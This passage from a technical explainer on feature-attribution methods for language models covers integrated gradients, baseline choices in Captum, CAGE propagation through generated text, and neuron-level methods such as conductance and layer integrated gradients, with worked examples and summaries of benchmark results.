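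Captum discards the scores of earlier answer tokens, which limits what the table can show. Suppose a model works through a sum by writing "3 + 2 = 5" and then "The answer is 5". The last "5" may depend almost entirely on the earlier "5", and on the numbers in the prompt only through that token. Captum keeps the earlier answer tokens fixed while it moves the prompt to the baseline, so the scores measure only the prompt's direct effect on each new token. With integrated gradients at the embedding layer, the earlier answer tokens would score zero even if Captum kept their scores, because their embeddings are the same at both ends of the path.

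### Following influence through the generated text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this practice row attribution and propose an alternative, CAGE. It works on top of any attribution method:

1. For each generated token, score all earlier tokens, both those in the prompt and those the model wrote.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
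3. Pass the share of every intermediate token back to the tokens that influenced it, until all of it reaches the prompt.

If $A$ is the matrix of normalised scores, with a row for each token and zeros in the prompt's rows, the total influence is

$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots.$$

The first term is direct influence, the second passes through one intermediate token, the third through two, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forwards in time. (Walker and Ewetz also print a sum for a single token, but as written it stops after one intermediate token, so code should follow the matrix formula.)

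Suppose a model receives a two-sentence prompt and writes a calculation, then an answer. The calculation depends 80% on the first sentence and 20% on the second. The answer depends 70% on the calculation and 30% on the second sentence. Row attribution credits only the second sentence, while CAGE gives the first sentence $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and the second $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$.

Walker and Ewetz tested this at the sentence level on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with five underlying methods. In one test, the models solved school arithmetic problems with added distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose attribution was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average, and coverage was higher with CAGE in 17 of 20 comparisons.

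Most of that gain came from methods that replace whole sentences. Coverage on Qwen 3 4B rose from 0.196 to 0.458 for ReAGent, which replaces text with another model's predictions. Coverage rose by only about 4% on average for integrated gradients, and fell slightly on two of the four models. CAGE did better in all 80 main tests that deleted sentences in order of their scores, with average gains of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets.

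The deletion results are consistent, which is good evidence that intermediate text matters, but the size of a CAGE score is harder to interpret. Normalisation makes every generated token pass on a full unit of influence, whether the earlier text determined it or barely affected it, and step 2 removes any evidence that a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz argue that both steps are necessary for stable propagation, and they present the graph as an abstraction, not as the model's internal computation.

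### What the baseline stands for

Because of completeness, the baseline determines the total of the attribution scores as well as how that total is divided. If the model's output for "Rome" is already high at the baseline, the scores will be small or will largely cancel, even if the prompt contains a lot of information about Rome.

| Baseline | What it compares each word with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
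| Zero vector | An embedding of no length | The model never meets it in training |
| Padding or unknown-word token | A token that carries no text | The model may never have learned to read it as missing text |
| Mean embedding | An average over the vocabulary | It matches no word |
| Mask token | A hidden word | Only some models learn what a mask means |
| Another sentence | A specific alternative | Words that both sentences share score zero |

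Padding is a common baseline for text classifiers, and Captum's tutorial on film reviews, *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, uses it. For a language model, a realistic alternative is often more informative. Captum's tutorial on text generation uses the prompt about Dave, the lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. By default, Captum's template input leaves a missing phrase blank, so removing "Dave" leaves a sentence without a subject. In the tutorial's results with Seattle as the replacement city, "Palm Coast" made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. Those scores compare Palm Coast with Seattle, and a different replacement city could reverse them.

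Some phrases also have to change together. Replacing Palm Coast with Seattle but leaving Florida in place produces a city that does not exist, so the tutorial groups city with state and name with pronoun.

This template input works only with perturbation methods. The gradient class accepts only token inputs and uses the same replacement token at every position. Using a realistic alternative sentence as the baseline for integrated gradients requires calling the underlying layer method directly, with an input and a baseline that have the same number of tokens.

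### Captum's default of zero

Captum's default baseline of zero is a vector of zeros if the user passes embeddings, but the token with ID 0 if the user passes text to the gradient class for language models.

The gradient class does not pass a baseline to integrated gradients, so the default of zero applies to the token IDs, before the model looks up their embeddings. Captum then substitutes the baseline token of its text input, which also defaults to 0. The baseline is therefore a prompt with token 0 in every position except those the user has chosen to skip. The path starts at that token's embedding rather than a vector of zeros.

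Captum's documentation describes 0 as a common ID for the unknown-word token. That is right for Llama 2, the model in the tutorial, but 0 is the padding token in BERT and the exclamation mark in GPT-2 and Llama 3. Code that uses 0 as the baseline for Llama 2 will therefore, if run unchanged on Llama 3, compare the prompt with a row of exclamation marks. The user can avoid this by naming the baseline token explicitly.

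With the default settings, "lives" scored highest of the input tokens in the tutorial's example about Dave's hobbies, ahead of his city and his profession. Captum doesn't provide a way to check that result, and a different baseline could easily change it.

### Averaging over baselines

Expected gradients avoids reliance on a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over a distribution of them:

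$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a random baseline and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The software draws one baseline and one point on the line from it to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. It averages the results over many draws rather than computing a full integral for each baseline. GradientSHAP, the version in Captum, can also add random noise to the input before each draw.

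When scores are averaged over several baselines, the exact scores add up to the target's value at the input minus its average value at the baselines. For $F = \min(2x, 1)$ at $x = 1$, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, and a baseline of 0.75 gives a score of 0 because the function is flat between 0.75 and 1. The average score is 0.5, which equals $1 - (0 + 1)/2$.

Averaging over baselines makes a score less dependent on one arbitrary choice but can hide a real difference. If "Palm Coast" makes golf more likely than "Seattle" does but less likely than the name of a golf resort does, the average may be close to zero. A small sample also adds noise. The Captum tutorial defines four name-and-pronoun pairs, two locations and five professions, which make 40 possible baselines, but averages over only three random draws.

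### Paths that stay close to words

Even when both ends of the path represent real text, the points between them do not, and the model may respond to those points in ways unrelated to how it processes real text.

Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren designed discretized integrated gradients (2021) to keep the path near real words. For each word in the input, the method builds a path of $m$ steps, working back from the word to the baseline:

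1. Look up the nearest neighbours of the current word among the embeddings of the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. One strategy picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already between those of the current point and the baseline. Another picks the neighbour that will have to move least in the next step.
3. Keep every coordinate of the anchor that lies in that range. Replace the others with the current point's value, moved $1/m$ of the way towards the baseline.
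4. Add the result to the path and repeat from the anchor's neighbours, then finish at the baseline.
5. Follow the path from the baseline to the input, multiply the gradient at each point by the change in each coordinate over the next step, and add up the products.

With a current point of (4, 4), a baseline of (0, 0) and $m = 4$, an anchor at (2, 5) becomes (2, 3). The first coordinate stays at 2 because it is in range. The second is out of range, so it becomes $4 - 4/4 = 3$. This correction keeps every coordinate moving in one direction, which a bent path needs to keep the axioms other than symmetry.

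A chain of near neighbours may stay close to the input word and leave a long last jump to the baseline, which the sum approximates poorly. To avoid this, uniform discretized integrated gradients (UDIG), a 2024 variant, starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for a real word near each one, and then corrects coordinates that are out of order.

Both methods treat each word separately, so even if every point is close to some word, the words at one step may not form a sentence. The original tests of both methods mainly used BERT-style classifiers, and the 2025 and 2026 comparisons below include neither.

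### What recent tests found

Three recent works on large language models appear to disagree about integrated gradients, but their set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | Liu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, 1B to 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Steerling-8B |
| Target | Logit of the correct next token | Log probability of preferred minus dispreferred response | Logit of an output token |
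| Baseline | Zero vector | Zero or masked embedding | Mask embedding learned in training |
| Token score | Norm | Signed sum | Signed sum |
| Test | Remove top tokens, measure fall in log probability | Steer the model, measure accuracy | Metrics for concepts, not input scores |

The third column refers to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

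Liu and colleagues find that the path distorts the scores. In one example, a Llama model predicts that a person is a "liberal". The plain gradient highlights the word "Columbia", but integrated gradients gives large scores to the earliest tokens. They found that the gradient close to the zero baseline was very large and concentrated almost entirely on those early tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the first positions regardless of the text. Further from the baseline, the gradient was often highest for words such as "and".

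Their benchmark used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets: LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and a set of German-English translations. Integrated gradients had the best average in one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, translation with Gemma 3 4B. The path hurt results more with some models than with others. On LAMBADA with Llama 3.2 3B, removing the tokens ranked highest by each method lowered the log probability by 0.69 for integrated gradients and 1.12 for gradient times input. On both Qwen models, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other, so the path made almost no difference.

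The results also depend on how tokens are removed. The main test replaced them with zero vectors. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead, integrated gradients no longer did worse on Gemma 3 1B or better on Gemma 3 4B, but it still did worse on Llama 3.2 3B.

Part of the distortion may come from combining a zero baseline with a norm. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before attention is applied. Shrinking an embedding towards zero hardly changes the rescaled vector, but it makes the gradient grow. A simple example is $f = x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$, gradient times input difference is $0.35/\alpha$ for $x_1$ and $-0.35/\alpha$ for $x_2$. These cancel in a signed sum but add up in a norm, where a sample at $\alpha = 0.05$ counts twenty times as much as one at $\alpha = 1$.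 In a real model the cancellation would be only partial, because the residual stream also carries the embedding at its original scale. Liu and colleagues also used only 20 steps, fewer than many texts needed in the tests of BERT models. Their results are strong evidence against this set-up, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients with a signed sum and a real token as baseline.

Nguyen and colleagues tested integrated gradients less directly and got more favourable results. They selected the three tokens with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, replaced each group with the baseline, and recorded how the hidden states changed. From 50 examples they extracted a direction for each layer, which they added to the model's activations as it generated text. On three benchmarks for truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given context, average accuracy was 59.8% with integrated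 gradients, 58.2% with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), 55.4% with plain gradients and 52.8% with random tokens. SmoothGrad did slightly better than integrated gradients on the context benchmark.

This shows that integrated gradients selected useful tokens for steering, even with only five steps. It does not show that the scores were accurate, since any method that finds roughly the right three tokens would do well. The comparison also left out gradient times input, the closest rival in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Both works could be right, because averaging along a path may improve on the bare gradient for one purpose while a zero baseline may spoil the ranking for another.

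Madsen and colleagues change the model instead of the attribution method. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding comes to represent "no information at this position" and is a natural baseline. Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent. This is an advantage at the baseline end of the path, but Madsen and colleagues go too far when they describe the whole path as states the model has trained on. The points between the baseline and the input blend the mask embedding with token embeddings, and such blends don't occur in training.

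Their formula also does not specify whether all the tokens move from mask to word together or one at a time. If they move together, the scores are complete, but a token's score can differ from the effect of masking that token, which is how Madsen and colleagues define input attribution. If only one token moves while the rest stay in place, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of masking it. One extra forward pass per token would then give the same score without a path.

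## How scores for hidden layers and neurons are defined

As the input moves from the baseline to the actual prompt, the activations of hidden neurons also change, but their rates of change are rarely constant or equal. A method that scores hidden neurons must therefore specify the path their activations follow. It must also specify whether to multiply each gradient by the neuron's activation, by the change in its activation, or by nothing. Several methods with similar names differ only in these choices, yet they can give the same neuron very different scores.

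### A network with two hidden neurons

The following network has one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = 2x, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_1 h_2.$$

At the baseline, $x = 0$, both neurons and the output are 0. At the input, $x = 1$, the first neuron is 2, the second is 1 and the output is 1. Between these points, $h_1$ rises steadily, while $h_2$ stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises at the same rate as $h_1$. The gradient of the output is $h_2/2$ with respect to $h_1$ and $h_1/2$ with respect to $h_2$, so each neuron's gradient depends on the other neuron's activation.

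| Method | What moves | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Internal influence | The input | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Conductance | The input | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | The input | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Layer integrated gradients | Both neurons together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IG-activations, as defined | One neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
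| Ablation | One neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ablation gives each neuron a score of 1 because setting either one to 0 makes the product 0. Only the scores from conductance and layer integrated gradients add up to the change in the output, and the two methods divide that change differently between the neurons.

In the formulas below, $h_j(\alpha)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ when the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and $g_j(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the target with respect to that neuron at the same point. The total change in the neuron's activation is $\Delta h_j = h_j(1) - h_j(0)$.

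### Activation and gradient times activation

The simplest score is the activation itself, $h_j(1)$. It doesn't depend on anything computed after the neuron. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so this score cannot show that the neuron lowers the output.

Gradient times activation takes the later layers into account, but only at the actual input:

$$\mathrm{GxA}_j = h_j(1)\, g_j(1).$$

In the example, the product is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for $h_1$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$ for $h_2$. These scores match the ablation results exactly because the output is linear in each neuron when the other stays fixed. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents the method as LayerGradientXActivation, with an option to return the gradient alone.

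The match breaks down when the output is a nonlinear function of a single neuron's value. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example in which the score is far too large. A neuron $y = x$ feeds an output of $\max(y - 1, 0)$, and the baseline is 0. At $x = 1.1$ the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, eleven times the output. (The paper places the input just below 1, where the gradient and the score are both 0, but the example works only with an input just above 1.) Subtracting $0.5y$ from the output changes the output to −0.45 and the score to +0.55, so even the sign is wrong.

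The opposite error, a score of 0 for a neuron whose effect has saturated, carries over from gradient times input.

Gradient times activation also compares the neuron's activation with zero, whereas the gradient estimate of activation patching, $\Delta h_j\, g_j(1)$, compares it with the neuron's activation on another input. This matters when the neuron is active at the baseline. If its activation is 5 on every input, gradient times activation gives it a score of five times its gradient, and the patching estimate gives it 0. Gradient times activation better estimates the effect of switching the neuron off, but the patching estimate is better for finding what distinguishes the prompt from the baseline.

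### Internal influence

Internal influence, which Klas Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the neuron's gradient while the input moves along its straight line:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int_0^1 g_j(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

For $h_1$, the gradient is 0 over the first half of the path and then rises to 0.5, so the average is 0.125. For $h_2$, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5.

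Averaging along the path deals with saturation, but the result is the change in output per unit of activation, so it depends on the neuron's scale. Halving the weight into $h_1$ and doubling the weight out of it leaves the network's output the same for every input, but doubles the internal influence of $h_1$ to 0.25. Its conductance stays the same because conductance also accounts for how much the activation changes, which a ranking by internal influence ignores.

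The sign of internal influence can also be misleading. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a neuron with activation $-x$ that passes straight to the output. At $x = 1$ the output is −1, but the neuron's internal influence is +1. This is correct as a rate, since raising the neuron's activation would raise the output, but wrong as a measure of the neuron's contribution.

Captum's InternalInfluence follows the formula and never multiplies by the activation. Its documentation describes the method as similar to integrated gradients with the layer as the input, but the path runs between inputs rather than activations, and the method doesn't multiply by the change in activation.

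### Conductance

Conductance starts from integrated gradients for the input and asks how much of each input's score passes through a given neuron. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to input $i$ is a sum over the neurons of a layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues, two of whom also co-invented integrated gradients, put this sum into the formula for integrated gradients and keep only the term for neuron $j$:

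$$\mathrm{Cond}_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Summing a neuron's conductance over all inputs gives its total conductance. If the inputs affect the output only through that layer, summing over the layer's neurons instead gives the integrated gradients of input $i$, so conductance also satisfies completeness. A neuron's score is zero if, along the path, the inputs never change it or it never affects the output.

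Calculated directly, this formula needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their TensorFlow version scaled badly, and they limited one experiment to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs disappears. The derivation has three steps:

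1. On the straight line, each input moves at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$. Since this does not depend on $\alpha$, it can go inside the integral.
2. Move the sum over inputs inside the integral as well, next to the only factor that depends on $i$ apart from the rate:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\right)d\alpha.$$

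3. By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 g_j(\alpha)\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This is the formula for a path method, with the layer's activations in place of the input. The path is the one that the activations actually trace as the input moves, and it usually bends. (The appendix of Arora and colleagues prints a straight line between the two sets of activations at this point, which would turn the formula into layer integrated gradients.)

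In the example, $h_1$ changes at a rate of 2 along the whole path, so its conductance is $2 \times 0.125 = 0.25$. The second neuron, $h_2$, changes only in the second half, also at a rate of 2, while its gradient rises from 0.5 to 1. Its conductance is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.75 = 0.75$. This is higher because $h_1$ is already large when $h_2$ starts to change. The first half of the rise in $h_1$ adds nothing to the conductance of $h_1$, because $h_2$ is still 0.

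Conductance therefore depends on when a neuron becomes active. If $h_2$ were $\max(0, 4x - 3)$, it would become active later but still end at 1, and the conductances would be 0.125 and 0.875. The ablation scores would not change, because the activations at both ends and everything after the layer would be the same.

A neuron can get a large score without any net change in its value. If we replace $h_2$ with a neuron that rises from 0 to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 by $x = 1$, the output is 0 at both ends, but the new neuron has a conductance of −0.5 and $h_1$ has one of +0.5. The new neuron rises while $h_1$ is small and falls while $h_1$ is large, so its fall subtracts more from the output than its rise adds. Patching this neuron's activation between the baseline and input runs would have no effect, because its value is the same in both.

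### Computing conductance

Software splits the path into $n$ steps and multiplies the change in activation over each step by a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient at the end of the step:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^n g_j\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\left[h_j\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right) - h_j\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{n}\right)\right].$$

One backward pass per step serves every neuron in the layer, so the computation is about the same as for ordinary integrated gradients.

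Captum's LayerConductance uses the gradient at the start of each step instead. With four equal steps, the example's scores are 0.375 and 0.875 with the later gradient, and 0.125 and 0.625 with the earlier one. Averaging the two sets of scores gives the exact values, 0.25 and 0.75. With 50 equal steps, the earlier gradient gives 0.24 and 0.74.

By default, LayerConductance places its points by the Gauss-Legendre rule, but the code never uses the rule's weights. It computes a plain sum whichever option the user picks, so doubling the number of steps only halves the error. Even if 50 steps are enough for integrated gradients on the input, they may be too few for LayerConductance.

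### Layer integrated gradients

Layer integrated gradients treats the layer as if it were the input. If $h$ and $h'$ are the layer's activations at the input and the baseline, then

$$\mathrm{LIG}_j = \Delta h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h' + t(h - h')\bigr)\,dt.$$

Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients works as follows:

1. Run the model on the baseline and on the actual input, and store the layer's activations from each run.
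2. Run the model on the actual input again, but replace the layer's activations with a point on the straight line between the two stored sets.
3. Take the gradient of the target with respect to the replaced activations.
4. Repeat for each point on the line, average the gradients and multiply by the change in activation.

In the example, the activations at position $t$ are $(2t, t)$. The gradients are $t/2$ and $t$, which average 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying these averages by the changes in activation, 2 and 1, gives each neuron a score of 0.5.

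No value of $x$ produces the points in the middle of this line. Halfway along, the activations are 1 and 0.5, but the first activation is 1 only at $x = 0.5$, where $h_2$ is still 0. In a language model, such combinations might trigger behaviour in later layers that no real activations would. Conductance has the advantage of using only activations that the earlier layers produce, but for text it gets them by running the model on blends of embeddings, which are not real inputs either.

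Layer integrated gradients and conductance agree when the layer's activations change at a constant rate as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. This is always true at the embedding layer, where both methods reduce to integrated gradients for the input. In later layers they can differ, because layer integrated gradients depends only on the activations at the baseline and the actual input and on the computation after the layer, while conductance also depends on how the earlier layers change the activations between those two points.

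The GreaterWrong essay *Interpretability* argues that the axes used to describe a layer's activations are arbitrary, so attributions should behave sensibly when the coordinates change. It argues for integrated gradients between layers by deriving the method from this requirement and four others. This requirement alone does not rule out conductance, because a linear change of coordinates also transforms the curved path. The premise is also weaker for MLP neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which is why Arora and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis.

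### IG-inputs and IG-activations

Researchers who search language models for circuits have mostly used two other variants, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs and IG-activations. Michael Hanna and colleagues (2024) introduced IG-inputs, and Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced IG-activations. Both variants usually compare a prompt with a counterfactual prompt, such as "The parents" with "The parent", which should be followed by a different verb form.

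IG-inputs averages the neuron's gradient while the input moves, then multiplies by the total change in activation:

$$\mathrm{IGinp}_j = \Delta h_j \int_0^1 g_j(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

IG-inputs multiplies internal influence by the neuron's change, the factor that internal influence leaves out. It equals conductance when the neuron changes at a constant rate, as $h_1$ does. The second neuron changes only in the second half of the path, where its gradient averages 0.75. IG-inputs multiplies its change by 0.5, the average over the whole path, which includes gradients from the half where the neuron did not change. The IG-inputs scores add up to 0.75, which is 0.25 less than the conductance total, and the second neuron accounts for all of the difference.

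Arora and colleagues say that IG-inputs misspecifies the path integral but is a reasonable approximation if the activation changes fairly steadily. They call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks omit it. The theoretical case for using conductance on transformers therefore lacks an empirical test.

With only a few steps, the choice of sample points matters more than the formula. In the example, both gradients are 0 at the baseline, so IG-inputs with a single sample there scores both neurons 0. With a single sample at the actual input, it scores both neurons 1. Arora and colleagues point out that the one-step version in a standard benchmark takes its gradient at the counterfactual prompt, whereas the ordinary gradient estimate of patching takes it at the original prompt.

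Captum has no method called IG-inputs, but LayerGradientShap, its layer version of GradientSHAP, can produce the same scores. It varies the model's input, as GradientSHAP does, but multiplies each gradient by the difference in the layer's activations. With one baseline and no added noise, the average over many draws is the IG-inputs score. LayerGradientShap uses five draws by default.

IG-activations moves the neuron itself and leaves the input alone:

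$$\mathrm{IGact}_j = \Delta h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{\,h_j = h_j(0) + t\,\Delta h_j}\,dt.$$

In this definition, only neuron $j$ moves, while the other neurons in its layer keep their values from the original prompt. Completeness then makes the score equal to the effect of patching in the counterfactual value, as it does for a token that moves alone from mask to word. In the example, the scores are 1 and 1, the same as with ablation, because the baseline activations are zero.

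The method therefore saves work over patching only if many neurons move in the same pass. Arora and colleagues report that their version takes 10 backward passes, which is too few to move thousands of neurons separately, so their code, which builds on that of Marks and colleagues, must move many at once. If it moves a whole layer, the scores are those of layer integrated gradients, which in the example are 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. The formula alone does not specify which neurons move together, so comparing published scores requires checking this.

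(In the same appendix, the sums for both variants lack the division by the number of steps. The omission multiplies every score by the same number, so it does not change rankings, but the scores are no longer estimates of an effect.)

When no counterfactual prompt is available, Arora and colleagues start the path from an activation of zero. Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients does not directly support this, because it always gets the starting activations by running the model on a baseline input. The two starting points are the same in the example, but they differ in a language model because a baseline prompt still activates many neurons.

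### Layers that the residual stream bypasses

Completeness for a hidden layer assumes that the output depends on the input only through that layer. The MLP neurons in one layer of a transformer do not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past them.

In the example, suppose that $h_1$ is the residual stream and $h_2$ is the only neuron in the chosen layer. The conductance of $h_2$ is still 0.75, but no other neuron in the layer accounts for the remaining 0.25. Captum compares the sum of the scores with the full change in the output, so it would report a convergence delta of −0.25 even if the integral were exact, and using more steps would not remove it.

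Layer integrated gradients now gives $h_2$ a score of 1 instead of 0.5, because the model runs on the actual input and $h_1$ stays at 2. In general, the scores for a bypassed layer add up to the output minus what the output would be if only that layer had its baseline activations. Captum's delta uses the output on the baseline input instead, so for MLP neurons it mixes numerical error with the effect of the bypass. The delta is 0 in this example because the output is 0 whenever $h_2$ is 0. One extra forward pass with the layer's stored baseline activations pasted in gives the correct total for the check.

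Adding scores from different layers counts some effects more than once, because a neuron's conductance includes its effect through neurons in later layers, whose own scores include the same effect.

By default, Captum scores a module's output. To score MLP neurons, the user has to select the down-projection and request scores for its input. The default would instead score the coordinates of the MLP block's output.

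### NeuronConductance and other confusing names

The conductance of one neuron can also be split among the inputs. In the earlier "Nobel Peace" network, for example, neuron A was $3x_N + x_P$, neuron B was $2x_P$, and the logit of "Prize" was $A + 3B$.

| | "Nobel" | "Peace" | Total for the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through neuron A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Through neuron B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total for the word | 3 | 7 | 10 |

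Captum's NeuronConductance returns one row of the inner table, such as 0 and 6 for neuron B. LayerConductance returns the right-hand column, and integrated gradients for the input returns the bottom row.

Captum's *Neuron Attribution* describes NeuronIntegratedGradients as integrated gradients with the chosen neuron as the output. For neuron B, the method scores "Nobel" 0 and "Peace" 2, which add up to B's activation. Nothing after the neuron affects these scores. In the first example, the method gives $x$ a score of 2 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$, even though $h_2$ has the larger conductance.

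The name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" can cause confusion. Shrikumar and colleagues used it for their fast version of total conductance, but Captum uses it for a method that does not involve the model's output.

| Captum's name | What receives a score | What the score explains |
|---|---|---|
| LayerConductance (Shrikumar and colleagues' "Neuron Integrated Gradients") | Each neuron in a layer | Model's output |
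| LayerIntegratedGradients | Each neuron in a layer | Model's output |
| NeuronConductance | Each input feature | Model's output, but only the part that flows through one neuron |
| NeuronIntegratedGradients | Each input feature | One neuron's activation |

If the user selects several neurons, NeuronIntegratedGradients explains the sum of their activations. NeuronConductance accepts only one neuron at a time, because it uses the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron, and a sum of neurons has no such gradient. The user can still run it for each neuron and add the results.

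### Why token numbers cannot be interpolated

Token IDs are only labels. Token 1,500 is halfway between tokens 1,000 and 2,000 but may be unrelated to either, and token 1,000.5 does not exist. Captum's *FAQ* explains that gradients with respect to token IDs do not exist. It recommends either replacing the embedding layer with a wrapper, so that the model accepts embeddings, or using LayerIntegratedGradients on the output of the embedding layer.

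This restriction affects only some of the hidden-layer methods. LayerConductance, InternalInfluence, NeuronConductance and NeuronIntegratedGradients all interpolate the model's inputs, so they need a model that accepts embeddings. LayerIntegratedGradients interpolates only the layer's activations and runs the model on the actual tokens, so it accepts token numbers whichever layer the user selects. Gradient times activation also accepts token numbers, because it doesn't interpolate anything. But conductance and layer integrated gradients can rank neurons differently deep inside a model, so convenience is a poor reason to replace conductance with layer integrated gradients there.

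### The first tests, on images and film reviews

The original tests of these methods, from 2018, used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image or a sentence. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested two networks, one that classified photographs from ImageNet and one that rated the sentiment of reviews. They scored each filter by adding up the scores of its neurons.

For the image network, they took 100 photographs and used each scoring method to find the ten highest-scoring filters in each photograph. They ablated these filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the raw score of the predicted label. For the sentiment network, which has 256 filters, they used 100 sentences from a collection of film reviews. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the effects of ablation.

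| Method | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Internal influence did worst on sentiment because it leaves out the scaling terms. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the word embeddings, whose values were mostly negative, so omitting them reversed many signs. Activation failed on both networks. In the sentiment network, some filters raised the prediction while others lowered it on the same sentence, and activation cannot distinguish the two because it is never negative.

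Gradient times activation beat conductance on both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result as an artefact. They argue that ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the test favours a method based on the gradient at the actual input. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to divide up the prediction among filters that act together, but it matters little to someone who wants to know which single unit to ablate, since the test measures exactly that. The image correlations also call for some caution, because the ten filters were selected separately for each method.

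Their other tests favour conductance. Ablating filters in order of conductance changed the image network's prediction after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues report no such figure for gradient times activation, the closest competitor.

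They also tested whether conductance and gradient times activation find filters that are useful for a whole class of images. For each of four sets of five labels, they used about 30 images per label to select filters and train a simple classifier on them, and about 20 per label to test it. With five filters, average accuracy was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, it was 87.8% and 84.4%, a small difference for a test set of this size. The result shows that conductance picks informative filters, but not that the network relies on them.

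Shrikumar and colleagues made the ablation test harder by removing many neurons at once. They used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with an all-black image as the baseline. In each of two layers, they selected the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline and set them all to their baseline values. They measured the error as the absolute difference between the actual change in the output and the sum of the neurons' scores. The main comparison was with DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes.

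| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

In this network, following the path with ten steps of conductance was no more accurate than taking a single gradient, and it took about 40 times as long. Increasing the steps to 100 did not help, so a coarse sum was not the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would reduce the runtime. They also warn against expecting the single gradient to do as well elsewhere, because it fails when units saturate.

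DeepLIFT's default settings cut the error in the second layer by 43%. The reduction came from the RevealCancel rule, which these settings apply to the fully connected layers. Captum's version of DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule, which did about as well here as the single gradient.

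## Methods with modified backward rules, from DeepLIFT to RelP

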